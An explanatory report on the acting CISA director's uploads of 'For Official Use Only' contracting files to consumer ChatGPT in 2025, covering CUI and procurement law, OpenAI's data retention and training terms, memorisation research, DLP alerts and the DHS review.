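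DHS wrote these rules long before ChatGPT, and they do not mention chatbots. They allow information to leave the government, since the guide is written for private companies that receive it. But DHS shares the material with those companies so that they can help protect critical infrastructure. Uploading a file to OpenAI's consumer service looks closer to sending it to a personal email account, because both move it to a system the government does not control.

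### The government-wide system meant to replace FOUO

"For Official Use Only" (FOUO) was one of many government labels for unclassified material, and by 2008 there were more than 100 of them. President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 in November 2010 to replace them with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Classified information falls under a separate presidential order on national security. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the detailed CUI rules.

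CUI covers unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect it. DHS defined FOUO in almost the opposite way, as sensitive information that no statute or regulation had categorised. In practice the two overlap, because DHS staff could stamp FOUO on a document that a law also protected. A bidder's confidential prices would probably qualify as CUI, while an awkward internal memo about a late contract might not, even if both were stamped FOUO.

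Under the regulation, old labels left on a document are "void" and no longer indicate that the information is protected. Taken literally, this would mean that the FOUO stamps on the acting director's files had no force under the government-wide rules. But the regulation let agencies drop their old markings on their own timetables, and DHS was slow. A DHS rule of June 2023 added CUI requirements to the department's contracts, according to *Homeland Cybersecurity* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Yet the Coast Guard began replacing FOUO only on 20 July 2026, as Barido announced in *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information* (2026).

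So at least part of DHS was still using FOUO in the summer of 2025, fifteen years after the executive order. It is less clear whether Management Directive 11042.1 was still formally in force across the whole department. In a September 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the CUI system from the National Archives, told agencies that the executive order required all of them to have a CUI programme already in place (ISOO, 2026).

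A void "For Official Use Only" marking would not help Gottumukkala much. The regulation requires staff to protect information that qualifies as CUI even if it has no CUI marking, so whether it covered his files would depend on their contents. If they did not qualify, the department's own rules could still apply. For example, the limit DHS set in 2023 on commercial chatbots depended on whether information was public, regardless of how it was marked.

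If the files did qualify as CUI, the regulation would have restricted who could receive them and how they could be sent. Anyone sharing CUI must reasonably expect the recipient to have a lawful government purpose for receiving it. Recipients outside the executive branch must also be authorised to have it and understand the basics of handling it, and the agency should sign an agreement with them where feasible. Agencies must send CUI electronically only through systems that meet at least the "moderate" federal standard for confidentiality, the middle of three levels.

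In a notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) applied these rules to chatbots, prohibiting agency staff from entering CUI into internet-enabled or external AI systems that do not meet the standards for protecting it. The notice came out eight months after Gottumukkala's uploads, so he could not have broken it. But ISOO presented it as guidance on the 2016 regulation, which suggests that careful officials could have reached the same conclusion in 2025.

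### Why the marking does not decide a public records request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and agencies can withhold only what falls under one of its exemptions. A marking is not an exemption, and the regulation requires agencies to base the decision on a document's content, whether or not it is marked as CUI. The DHS guide likewise provides for case-by-case review of FOUO material.

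The department's standard FOUO warning states only that a document contains information that "may be exempt" from release. DHS appears to have released one email with that warning in response to a FOIA request. Someone crossed out the marking and removed personal names under the privacy exemption. DHS could release a contracting file the same way, with a company's confidential rates removed and the rest legible.

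The uploads could matter even if the public might have been able to get the same files through a FOIA request, because a request gives officials the chance to read a document and remove the sensitive parts before releasing it. An official who uploads the whole file skips that review. Under the regulation, an unauthorised disclosure also does not end the government's duty to control the information, so CUI in an uploaded file would still be CUI afterwards.

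### What contracting files can contain

Two federal laws protect some of the information in contracting files. One, the Procurement Integrity Act, covers two kinds of nonpublic information defined in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Obtaining and Disclosing Certain Information*. "Contractor bid or proposal information" comes from bidders and includes their cost data and labour rates. "Source selection information" is what an agency uses to choose between them, including proposed prices, evaluations and rankings.

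The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on disclosing and obtaining procurement information* bars officials who have access to either kind of information through their work from knowingly disclosing it before the agency awards the contract. The U.S. Code's *Penalties and administrative actions* applies criminal penalties only to someone who trades the information for something of value or uses it to obtain or give a competitive advantage, which would not cover an official who was merely careless.

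The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) is broader in some respects. It bars federal employees from disclosing, without legal authority, certain business information they learn through their jobs, such as a company's trade secrets, operations or profits. The ban still applies after the agency awards a contract. An employee who violates it faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must also lose the job. The text does not include the word "knowingly", but courts often require some guilty knowledge even when a criminal law does not mention it.

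Nothing published shows that Gottumukkala's files contained information protected by either Act. The four documents below illustrate what an agency's contracting files can hold, but it is not known whether he uploaded anything similar.

| Contracting file | Who could gain from it | Law that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Draft statement of work | A company that saw it before its rivals | Perhaps neither Act, unless an official had marked it as source selection information |
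| Vendor's unpublished price | A competing vendor | Procurement Integrity Act before the award; possibly the Trade Secrets Act at any time |
| Source-selection evaluation | A bidder, or a losing company that wants to challenge the award | Procurement Integrity Act before the award; Trade Secrets Act if it repeats a company's confidential details |
| Description of network defences | A foreign intelligence service or criminal hackers | CUI rules, more probably than either Act |

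A statement of work describes what the contractor will have to do. The agency normally publishes a version when it invites bids, so a draft is most valuable in the weeks before that. A company that saw it early could start hiring the right staff or looking for partners before its rivals. After publication, the draft may be almost worthless, even though it is still marked FOUO. Drafts are not on the Procurement Integrity Act's list of source selection information, but an official can add a document to that category if disclosing it would jeopardise the purchase.

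A leaked price can cost taxpayers money as well as hurt the company that offered it. Suppose one vendor offers to do a job for $4.2 million and a rival was planning to offer $3.8 million. If the rival learns the first price, it can raise its own to $4.1 million and still be cheaper, and the government pays $300,000 more. The Procurement Integrity Act covers figures submitted in connection with a bid or proposal, but it might not cover a rough estimate that a salesperson gave over the phone months earlier. After the award, the total price often becomes public, but the labour rates behind it may stay confidential.

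The Procurement Integrity Act applies most clearly to source-selection evaluations, because it lists technical evaluations, cost evaluations and rankings as protected information. If the agency is still accepting revised proposals, a bidder who read the evaluation could fix the weaknesses in its own offer. After the award, a losing company could search the evaluation for mistakes to use in a formal protest. The government also has an interest in keeping evaluators' opinions private, since evaluators may write less frankly if they expect bidders to read their comments.

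A description of network defences is potentially the most dangerous of the four. CISA buys security products and services, so one of its contracts could describe which tools protect a network, how staff have set them up and what they fail to cover. An intruder could use that information until the equipment was replaced, which might be years after the contract was awarded. CISA also helps other civilian agencies defend their networks, so those might be harmed too.

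The Procurement Integrity Act protects competition for contracts, and the Trade Secrets Act mostly protects information about private businesses, so a DHS employee's description of a DHS network might fall outside both. It would still be an obvious candidate for FOUO, because the DHS guide lists system security plans and data about the department's internal computer systems. The laws that might apply to a file are therefore a poor guide to how much harm its exposure could do.

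The unnamed DHS official who praised Gottumukkala for "wrangling contracts" to save money gave one slight clue to what the uploaded files were about. If he uploaded them as part of that work, they may have concerned contracts that CISA already had. The Procurement Integrity Act's ban on disclosure before an award would then matter less, and the contractors' confidential prices and methods would matter more. But the official did not connect the praise to the uploads, and an agency looking for savings may also be reviewing purchases it has not yet made.

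### "Unclassified, so minor" and "marked, so serious"

The officials who criticised Gottumukkala agreed that none of the files was classified, which makes it much less likely that he exposed, say, the identity of an intelligence source. But unclassified files can still be sensitive, because classification is based on harm to national security, not on harm to a bidder or to fair competition. A vendor's undisclosed price would normally be unclassified, and revealing it could still be a crime. DHS also applies FOUO to information whose release could put its staff in physical danger.

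The marking alone doesn't prove that the files were seriously sensitive. TechRepublic wrote that such markings typically apply to documents whose exposure could create "security, operational, or reputational risks" for the government, though under the CUI rules, at least, an agency may not mark a document simply because its contents are embarrassing. A fifty-page document can also be marked because of one sensitive paragraph, so the regulation encourages agencies to mark each section separately to show readers which parts need protection.

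The marking is more useful for judging Gottumukkala's actions than for judging the damage. The DHS guide makes holders of FOUO documents responsible for knowing how to handle them. Under the CUI regulation, people who think a marking is wrong should report it and keep protecting the information until the dispute is settled. If the acting director thought a marking on one of his files was unnecessary, he was better placed than most employees to get it removed.

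Publishing the files would settle how sensitive they were, but it could also expose sensitive information. DHS could answer most of the question at much less risk by listing each file's document type and date, whether the contract had been awarded when the acting director uploaded the file, and whether the file included a company's confidential information or details of a network's defences.

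## Where files uploaded to consumer ChatGPT go

If the officials' account is right, OpenAI received copies of the acting director's files and probably still had at least some of their contents that autumn, even if he had deleted them. It may also have used the files to train its models, depending on his account type and settings, which neither he nor CISA has disclosed. But it is very unlikely that a stranger could learn anything from the files by asking ChatGPT, so the copies on OpenAI's servers are a bigger risk than the model.

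### A file's path in the summer of 2025

OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June, contains the terms OpenAI used that July and August. It also includes a section on US state privacy laws, so American users probably had the same or very similar terms. It covers only personal accounts, since OpenAI's business products have separate contracts.

When a user attaches a file, the browser or app sends a copy to OpenAI, which keeps data on servers in the United States and other countries. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, the company stores even Mac app uploads in the cloud and ties them to the user's account. OpenAI also records the date and time of each request, so its records could show whether Gottumukkala was still using ChatGPT in August, as the alerts suggest, or had stopped in mid-July, as CISA says.

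ChatGPT then converts the document into text that a language model can process. It pulls the relevant passages into the conversation, which may be only a few pages of a long contract. According to OpenAI's help page on deleting files, these passages last as long as the conversation and only the user can see them. The chatbot's answer can also repeat them. If Gottumukkala asked for a summary of a bid, for example, the vendor's price might appear in the file, the extracted passages and the summary.

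The chat normally stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI's usual practice that summer was to remove a deleted chat from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). ChatGPT also offered temporary chats, which never appeared in the user's history and which OpenAI kept for up to 30 days.

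In the meantime, some people could read the chat. The June 2025 policy let outside companies handle users' data for purposes such as hosting, customer support and safety monitoring. Under OpenAI's current guidance, which is more specific, authorised staff and contractors may view a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, help the user or fix a fault, deal with legal matters, or improve the models if the user has not opted out. OpenAI also says it logs all such access. If it did so in 2025, it could tell DHS whether anyone had opened the acting director's chats.

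OpenAI trained its models on data from personal accounts by default. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* noted that this included Plus subscribers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an academic analysis of AI companies' policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to do so.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that, as of August 2025, it separated chats from users' accounts before training on them, removed duplicates from its training data, and masked personal information such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. These steps protect people's privacy but would do little to protect the contents of a government contract. A filter for personal information would probably not remove a vendor's price or a description of a firewall, and separating a chat from Gottumukkala's account would not remove CISA's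 name from the contract.

The acting director could have turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train models on his chats, and perhaps did. But according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the setting affects only new conversations, so changing it after the August alerts would not have protected files he had already uploaded. Deleting the chats then would not have removed anything a model had already learned from them.

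### OpenAI's terms today

The main terms have changed little since then. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, the company may train on personal users' content unless they opt out, and it aims to remove deleted chats within 30 days. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, lists a newer US version, effective 10 September, with the same opt-out.

An official who uploaded the wrong file now might not remove it by deleting the chat, because ChatGPT can save files separately from chats, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The 30-day limit also does not apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified, meaning stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

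Even after a user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or thumbs down, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company also asks people not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used".

### The court order against deletion

A court order interrupted OpenAI's usual deletions in the summer of 2025. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the paper and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all of them. But on 13 May, three days before Gottumukkala left his job in South Dakota, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had asked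 for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also covered business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed to keep none of their data. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the plans for large organisations and universities. According to OpenAI, the court confirmed on 27 May that Enterprise was outside the order.

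If Gottumukkala had a personal account, his chats stayed in it unless he deleted them, and OpenAI had to keep any he deleted in July or August. It is less certain that OpenAI had to keep the original files, because Wang referred to "output log data" and did not mention uploads. OpenAI described its duty more broadly, as retaining "consumer ChatGPT and API content", but it may have deleted some uploaded files and kept only the answers about them, which could still contain the sensitive parts.

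The order also limited what DHS could have achieved by asking OpenAI to remove the files, one of the things Grassley wanted to know about. A request in August would probably have taken the chats out of ordinary use, but OpenAI could not have destroyed them without the court's permission.

OpenAI appealed the order. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this counted against the common belief that the company trains on all user data regardless of what it has promised. The appeal is some evidence that OpenAI respects its users' settings, although the company also had a commercial reason to appeal. Willison expected the order to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

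The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York and dated 9 October 2025, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. On 22 October OpenAI wrote that it was storing "limited historical" user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, has entries up to October 2026 and does not mention destroying that data, so chats that Gottumukkala deleted in the summer of 2025 may well still exist.

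The publishers do not appear to have received anything from that store, but they have received some older chats. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI lost a further appeal and complied, under controls meant to stop the publishers from copying irrelevant material. OpenAI wrote in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so it cannot include anything Gottumukkala uploaded.

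Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They predate a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, describes a filter that OpenAI allegedly introduced soon after the Times sued. If it is the same filter, these logs also predate the acting director's chats.

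The publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes one of their lawyers, who accused the company of "making misrepresentations" for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs. This is one side's allegation, but almost everything publicly known about how OpenAI handles chats comes from OpenAI, so DHS would do better to get written answers from the company than to rely on its help pages.

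### Whether an upload can help answer other people's prompts

TechRepublic wrote that information uploaded to public ChatGPT "may be used to help improve responses for other users". This is true in a weak sense, because OpenAI trains on conversations by default and expects its models to improve as a result. A reader could easily take the quote to mean that ChatGPT searches one person's files to answer another person's question, but according to OpenAI's help page, only the user who uploaded a file can see its contents.

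Retention, training, memorisation and retrieval by a stranger are separate events. OpenAI can keep a file for years without training on it. Training on the file would slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Most documents can't be recovered from the weights, even in part.

Memorisation is the exception. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, so that the model gives that text a very high probability. Even if a model had memorised a text, a stranger would have to enter a prompt that brought it out, and then recognise it as genuine.

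TechRepublic also noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, which raised concerns about how quickly sensitive material might spread. The number of users matters only if a model has memorised the material. In that case, more users mean more chances for someone to come across it, though most would not recognise what it was.

### What memorisation studies have measured

Language models sometimes repeat their training data. Work published in 2021 showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce software licences, code and personal details. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, with the caveat that these are averages from particular methods, models and datasets. The averages include a lot of text that appeared many times in training, and a confidential contract should not appear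 that often.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to a file that appears once. The researchers trained pairs of models on almost identical data, but added extra texts, such as book passages and biographies, to the data for one model in each pair. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

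Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A password that appeared once in the smaller dataset was easier to recover than the same password in the larger one. In other models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts at different stages of training and found that models could forget texts they did not see repeatedly.

Both results suggest that a single contract is fairly safe in a large commercial model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as were used for the largest Hubble models. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that models seldom memorise text that is rarely duplicated. But it also found that larger models memorise more, and OpenAI's are presumably much larger than 8 billion parameters.

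In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models repeat training text when no one is trying to extract it. They checked 200,000 outputs from three models whose full training data is public, and counted those that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (roughly 40 words) of training text.

Such a passage appeared in 0.4–0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, 1.4–2.8% when they were sentences new to the model but close in subject to its training data, and 9.0–13.6% when they were the openings of real training documents. Most of the passages in that last group came from a document other than the one in the prompt. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens of the prompted document in only 1.0–2.2% of cases, and most of those documents had duplicates in the training data. A contract that appeared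 only once should be reproduced less often.

But they also found that when the models wrote without any prompt, between 1.9% and 41.4% of outputs contained a long passage from the training data. Most of these passages were boilerplate, but in two of the models, about 5–7% of outputs included a long passage that occurred only once in the data. So a text that appears only once can still be reproduced, though the chance that an output would repeat one particular contract is tiny because the training data contains billions of tokens.

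Apparent leaks can also be coincidences. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) tested models on sequences that each occurred once in training. When the target was a four-token name, as many as 90% of the seemingly memorised cases were just statistically common text.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends testing models on comparable text that they have never seen. According to its figures, cited by Barmina and colleagues, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of training texts and 0.02% of unseen ones, so a long match is good evidence of memorisation. With ten tokens, which is longer than most prices, the model reproduced unseen text about a quarter as often as training text.

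None of these rates comes from ChatGPT. Barmina and colleagues tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and warn against applying the results to models that have. In a published outline of its training, OpenAI mentions users' chats at this later stage, when human feedback shapes the model's answers, but does not list them among the sources for the initial training on huge amounts of text.

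This could raise or lower the risk. Datasets for later training can be small, and the Hubble results suggest that a document has more influence in a small dataset. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) investigates leaks from models that companies have trained further on small collections of their users' conversations. But OpenAI trains its chatbots not to repeat training data, and it has not published how often this training fails.

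### A vendor's price in the training data

Suppose one of the files contained a vendor's unpublished price of $4.2 million, and the price appeared once in the training data for a later version of ChatGPT. A rival could learn the price from the chatbot only if all of the following were true:

| Condition | Is there a measured rate? |
|---|---|
| Training was on when Gottumukkala uploaded the file | No. It was on by default for personal accounts, but his setting is unknown |
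| OpenAI chose the chat for training and did not filter out the price | No |
| The model memorised the passage | Only for other models: 0.1–10% of all training sequences in earlier estimates, and probably less for text seen once |
| The rival's prompt brought the passage out | Only for open base models: 1.0–2.2% when the prompt was the document's own opening, mostly for duplicated documents |
| OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop it | No |
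| The rival could tell that the price was genuine | No |
| The price was still secret and useful | No |

Multiplying these rates together would count memorisation twice, because the rate for extracting a passage already reflects whether the model memorised it. Most of the other steps also have no rate to include.

Even if the file was in the training data and the safeguards did nothing, the risk would be low. At a rate of 2.2%, about one in 45 attempts would recover the price, but only for someone who already had the 40 or so words before it. A rival with that much of a confidential file would probably have the price too.

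A more realistic rival would ask ChatGPT what the vendor had bid. Nobody has measured how often that works for a document that appears only once in the training data. ChatGPT might refuse, or it might make up a plausible amount. Even if it correctly answered $4.2 million, the rival would have little reason to trust that figure over the $3.9 million it gave the next time. A model is also far more likely to have memorised a contract's standard clauses, which appear in thousands of public documents, than the bid.

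The delay also reduces the risk, because OpenAI would have to train and release a new model before anyone could ask it about the file, and by then the agency might have awarded the contract. The delay helps less with a description of network defences, but an intruder would want accurate details, and a chatbot would be a poor source because it often produces false ones.

### Risks from the stored copy

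A hacker who broke into OpenAI's systems, or into Gottumukkala's account, could read the whole file, including the vendor's name and the price, even if the model had memorised none of it. A breach is probably the most serious of the risks, especially if any of the files described network defences, because foreign intelligence services have the skill and motive to attempt one. The court order may have increased the danger by preserving deleted chats, although OpenAI moved them to a separate system that few people can open.

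OpenAI's staff or contractors are more likely to have accessed the files, since the company allows this for fairly ordinary reasons, but their access is less likely to have done harm. A reviewer checking a chat for abuse has no particular use for a CISA contract and must keep it confidential. A dishonest employee could still copy it, but the access logs should make that person easier to find.

A subpoena is slower and more public. OpenAI's June 2025 policy allowed it to share users' data when legally required, and the Times case shows that a lawsuit can reach the chats of people who aren't involved in it. De-identification would not necessarily remove a price or the name of a security product. But a judge can limit who sees the material, as Wang did with a protective order, and DHS could ask for more protection if it knew its files might be included.

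ChatGPT users can expose a conversation by sending others a link to it, which lets them read whatever it contains. No official has suggested that Gottumukkala did this. A shared link is the easiest of the four risks to rule out, because anyone with access to his account could check for one.

OpenAI does not publish rates for any of these events, so the ranking is a judgement. But in each case the outsider gets a readable copy, or at least a large part of one. The outsider could get the same thing from the model only if several unlikely steps all succeeded.

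### ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Gov and DHSChat

How much of this risk Gottumukkala could have avoided depends on the alternative. OpenAI sells versions of ChatGPT to organisations, and DHS had DHSChat.

| Version | Training on what users enter | Retention | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT (Free, Plus or Pro) | On by default, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; the court order suspended deletion in the summer of 2025 | OpenAI and its contractors |
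| ChatGPT Enterprise | Off by default | The customer's administrators decide, and OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days; exempt from the court order | OpenAI, under a contract with the customer |
| ChatGPT Gov | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| DHSChat | Presumably none by OpenAI, because the data stays inside federal networks | Presumably up to DHS | DHS |

OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov in early 2025. The House Budget Committee's *Open AI releases ChatGPT Gov for U.S. Government Agencies* (2025) describes it as a way for agencies to use OpenAI's models "while utilizing internal safety protocols". This suggests agencies would have more control than with a personal account, but the committee did not describe the terms on training or retention, or where the data would be stored.

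A company can promise not to train on data and still keep it. OpenAI did not train on data from customers of ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller businesses, by default, but the court order still covered their deleted chats.

ChatGPT Enterprise would have avoided both of those problems, but the files would still have gone to OpenAI, whereas DHSChat would have kept them inside federal networks. A contract with OpenAI could have made sending the files there acceptable, but DHS would have had to agree to it first.

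## What the security alerts and the damage assessment established

If the officials described the alerts accurately, monitoring software detected sensitive material being uploaded to ChatGPT. The alerts don't show that anyone outside the government misused the material, and they don't establish whether Gottumukkala uploaded it in July or August. DHS assessed the possible damage that August but has not published its conclusions. Federal law probably did not require it to tell Congress.

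### How software can catch an upload

Data loss prevention (DLP) software most likely produced the alerts. No official has named the product, and CISA's configuration is not public, but DLP software generally works in one of two places.

One place to detect an upload is the employee's own computer, where a small program monitors the browser. When the user attaches a file or pastes text into a chat window, the program can read the content before the browser encrypts it.

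The other is the gateway that connects the agency's network to the internet. Traffic to ChatGPT is encrypted, so a gateway can normally record only how much data a computer sent to OpenAI. To inspect the contents, the agency sets its computers to trust the gateway's security certificate. The gateway can then decrypt each request, check it, re-encrypt it and send it on. Neither method works on an employee's personal phone using a mobile network, so the alerts suggest that Gottumukkala used a government device or network.

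The simplest check is a search for particular words, which works well for FOUO files. The Department of Homeland Security's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), an early version of the department's FOUO directive, told staff to print the marking at the bottom of the front cover and of every page containing such information. If staff still did this in 2025, a forty-page contract would have contained about forty markings for the software to detect.

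A word search can miss a scanned page or a paragraph copied without its footer. Fingerprinting covers part of that gap. The agency registers its sensitive documents, and the software computes a short code for each passage and compares outgoing text with the stored codes. It can recognise an unmarked paragraph, but only if the agency has registered the source document, and a recent draft may not be registered yet.

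The agency's settings determine whether a match leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. TechRepublic described the alerts as automated warnings "designed to prevent the loss or mishandling of government data", but a warning can arrive after the file has been uploaded.

It is unclear who received the warnings. The acting director's conduct would look much worse if he clicked past a message on his screen than if the alerts went only to analysts. IBTimes UK reprinted a social media post that called them "insider threat alerts", which suggests software meant to flag suspicious employees. TechRepublic and Hansen described them only as security warnings.

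CISA blocked ChatGPT for most staff, so there were no uploads to inspect. Gottumukkala's exception removed that block, so the software had to catch anything sensitive by itself. An agency may also choose less strict settings for a permitted site, because a strict rule would interrupt approved work whenever it misfired. For example, it might only log a match there that it would block on an unknown website.

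### Why an alert is not proof of harm

Suppose an agency's DLP software inspects 20,000 uploads in a month, and 100 of them contain a sensitive document (all figures here are invented). The software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 199, or 1%, of the other 19,900. The security team gets 289 alerts, and fewer than a third of them concern a sensitive document.

Of the 90 correct alerts, 60 were for files going to a contractor's approved system. The other 30 were for files going somewhere they shouldn't. The software blocked 20 of those files and ten left the network. Of the agency's 289 alerts, perhaps one was for a file that reached somebody who could misuse it. The software gave no alert for another ten sensitive documents, any of which could have done more damage.

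The alerts about Gottumukkala were more informative than a typical alert. The officials said that the files were marked "For Official Use Only" and reached ChatGPT, and that he reviewed the uploads with senior DHS officials. If so, the alerts were not false alarms and the uploads were not blocked. The alerts cannot show whether anyone who might misuse the files saw them, because the software monitors only the agency's side of the connection.

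"Several alerts" could also mean several documents or just one. A single marked contract could set off three alerts, from a word search on the laptop, a second word search at the gateway and a fingerprint match.

### July or August

CISA said the acting director last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, but one official said there were alerts in the first week of August, about two to three weeks later. Both dates could be right. However, software that inspects traffic as it passes would normally raise an alert almost immediately, so the gap needs an explanation.

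The alerts may have lagged behind the uploads. A laptop away from the agency's network can store its records and send them when it reconnects. A security team can also write a new rule and run it over stored data, so that a July upload produces an August alert. DHS had a reason to write new rules that summer, since it had just banned commercial chatbots. But nobody has reported a new rule or a technical delay, and two weeks would be a long delay for software meant to catch leaks.

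Alternatively, someone may have found the uploads while checking old records. A search in early August could have covered everything he typed in June and July and would probably have produced several matches at once, which an official might later remember as several alerts in one week. But TechRepublic attributed the detection to sensors and automated warnings, which suggests that the software caught the uploads by itself.

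McCarthy said that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July under "an authorized temporary exception". The ordinary reading is that he stopped then, and the officials did not accuse him in their published remarks of carrying on without permission. Read very literally, though, the statement leaves room for unauthorised use in August. If the exception had ended and the block was back in place, he could not have reached the site from a government computer. A blocked visit can produce an alert too, but not one involving an uploaded file. If the exception was still running in August, he could have used ChatGPT with permission, and CISA's mid-July date would be wrong.

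Either side may also be mistaken. The detail about the first week of August comes from one official, whose account appeared more than five months later. CISA's date comes from its press office, which had a motive to make Gottumukkala's use look brief. In her published remarks, McCarthy doesn't say whether she got the date from a log, the paperwork for the exception or Gottumukkala himself.

Some kind of late detection is perhaps slightly more likely than continued use or a mistake, because both dates could then be correct. But the published accounts contain no direct evidence of a delay. There is better evidence that officials dealt with the uploads in August. All four officials said that Gottumukkala met Costello and Fisher that month to discuss the incident, according to The American Bazaar's *Indian American acting cyber chief accused of leaking sensitive files* (2026).

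A few records would probably settle the dispute:

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| DLP alert | When the upload took place and when the software raised the alert |
| Gateway log | Each connection from his computer to ChatGPT, and how much data it sent |
| Log on his computer | Which files he attached, and when |
| History of the exception | When CISA opened and closed his access |
| OpenAI's account records | When he used the account, including from a personal device |

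The alert itself would be the most useful if it gives the times of both the upload and the alert. If the upload was in July and the alert in August, detection was late. If both were in August, CISA's date is wrong.

DHS should have had most of these records. A 2021 White House memo set rules for how agencies collect and keep security logs. In *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, Young (2025), who ran the White House budget office, distinguished logs for spotting problems as they happen from logs for reconstructing an incident afterwards. Young told CISA to publish a model for both by 30 April 2025, a few weeks before Gottumukkala arrived. CISA was therefore supposed to show other agencies how to keep the kind of records that would resolve this dispute.

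CyberScoop (2026) reported that the budget office replaced the 2021 memo in May 2026. Under the new rules, agencies measure their own progress in areas including log collection and data retention, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). DHS has not said whether it still has the logs from the summer of 2025.

### The DHS review

The review appears to have involved Mazzara and McCord at DHS headquarters and Fisher and Costello at CISA. Pairing a lawyer with a technology chief at each level makes sense, because the lawyer can judge which laws or contracts protect a file and the technology chief can find out what left the network. None of the four has publicly confirmed his role. TechRepublic wrote that Mazzara and Costello did not respond to requests for comment and that McCord and Fisher could not be reached.

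Costello and Fisher worked for the acting director they were advising, but Mazzara and McCord, the department officials involved, did not. The department's involvement therefore mattered more than it would have in an ordinary employee's case. TechRepublic took it as a sign of how seriously the department treated the incident, but it may also have been the only sensible way to review an agency head's conduct.

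The term "damage assessment" may make the review sound more serious than it was. Under the Department of Energy's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023), officials may have to do a formal damage assessment after a suspected compromise of Top Secret information, nuclear weapon data or other tightly restricted material. FOUO files are far less sensitive. DHS may use the term more loosely, and TechRepublic called the review an "internal assessment".

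TechRepublic wrote that, under Department of Homeland Security (DHS) policy, an exposure of sensitive but unclassified information should lead to an investigation of its cause and effect and a decision on discipline. DHS's 2004 directive required anyone who learned of an unauthorised disclosure to report it to the local security official and the document's originator by the next working day, but the inquiry into cause and effect took place only "at the request of the originator". DHS revised the directive in 2005 and may have dropped this condition. If it still applied in 2025, the originator, quite possibly a CISA contracting office, would have had to request an inquiry into its own boss.

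To establish the cause, the reviewers would have needed to find out why Gottumukkala thought he could upload the files, or whether he had considered the question. He might not have received instructions, or he might have misunderstood or ignored them, and each case would need a different remedy.

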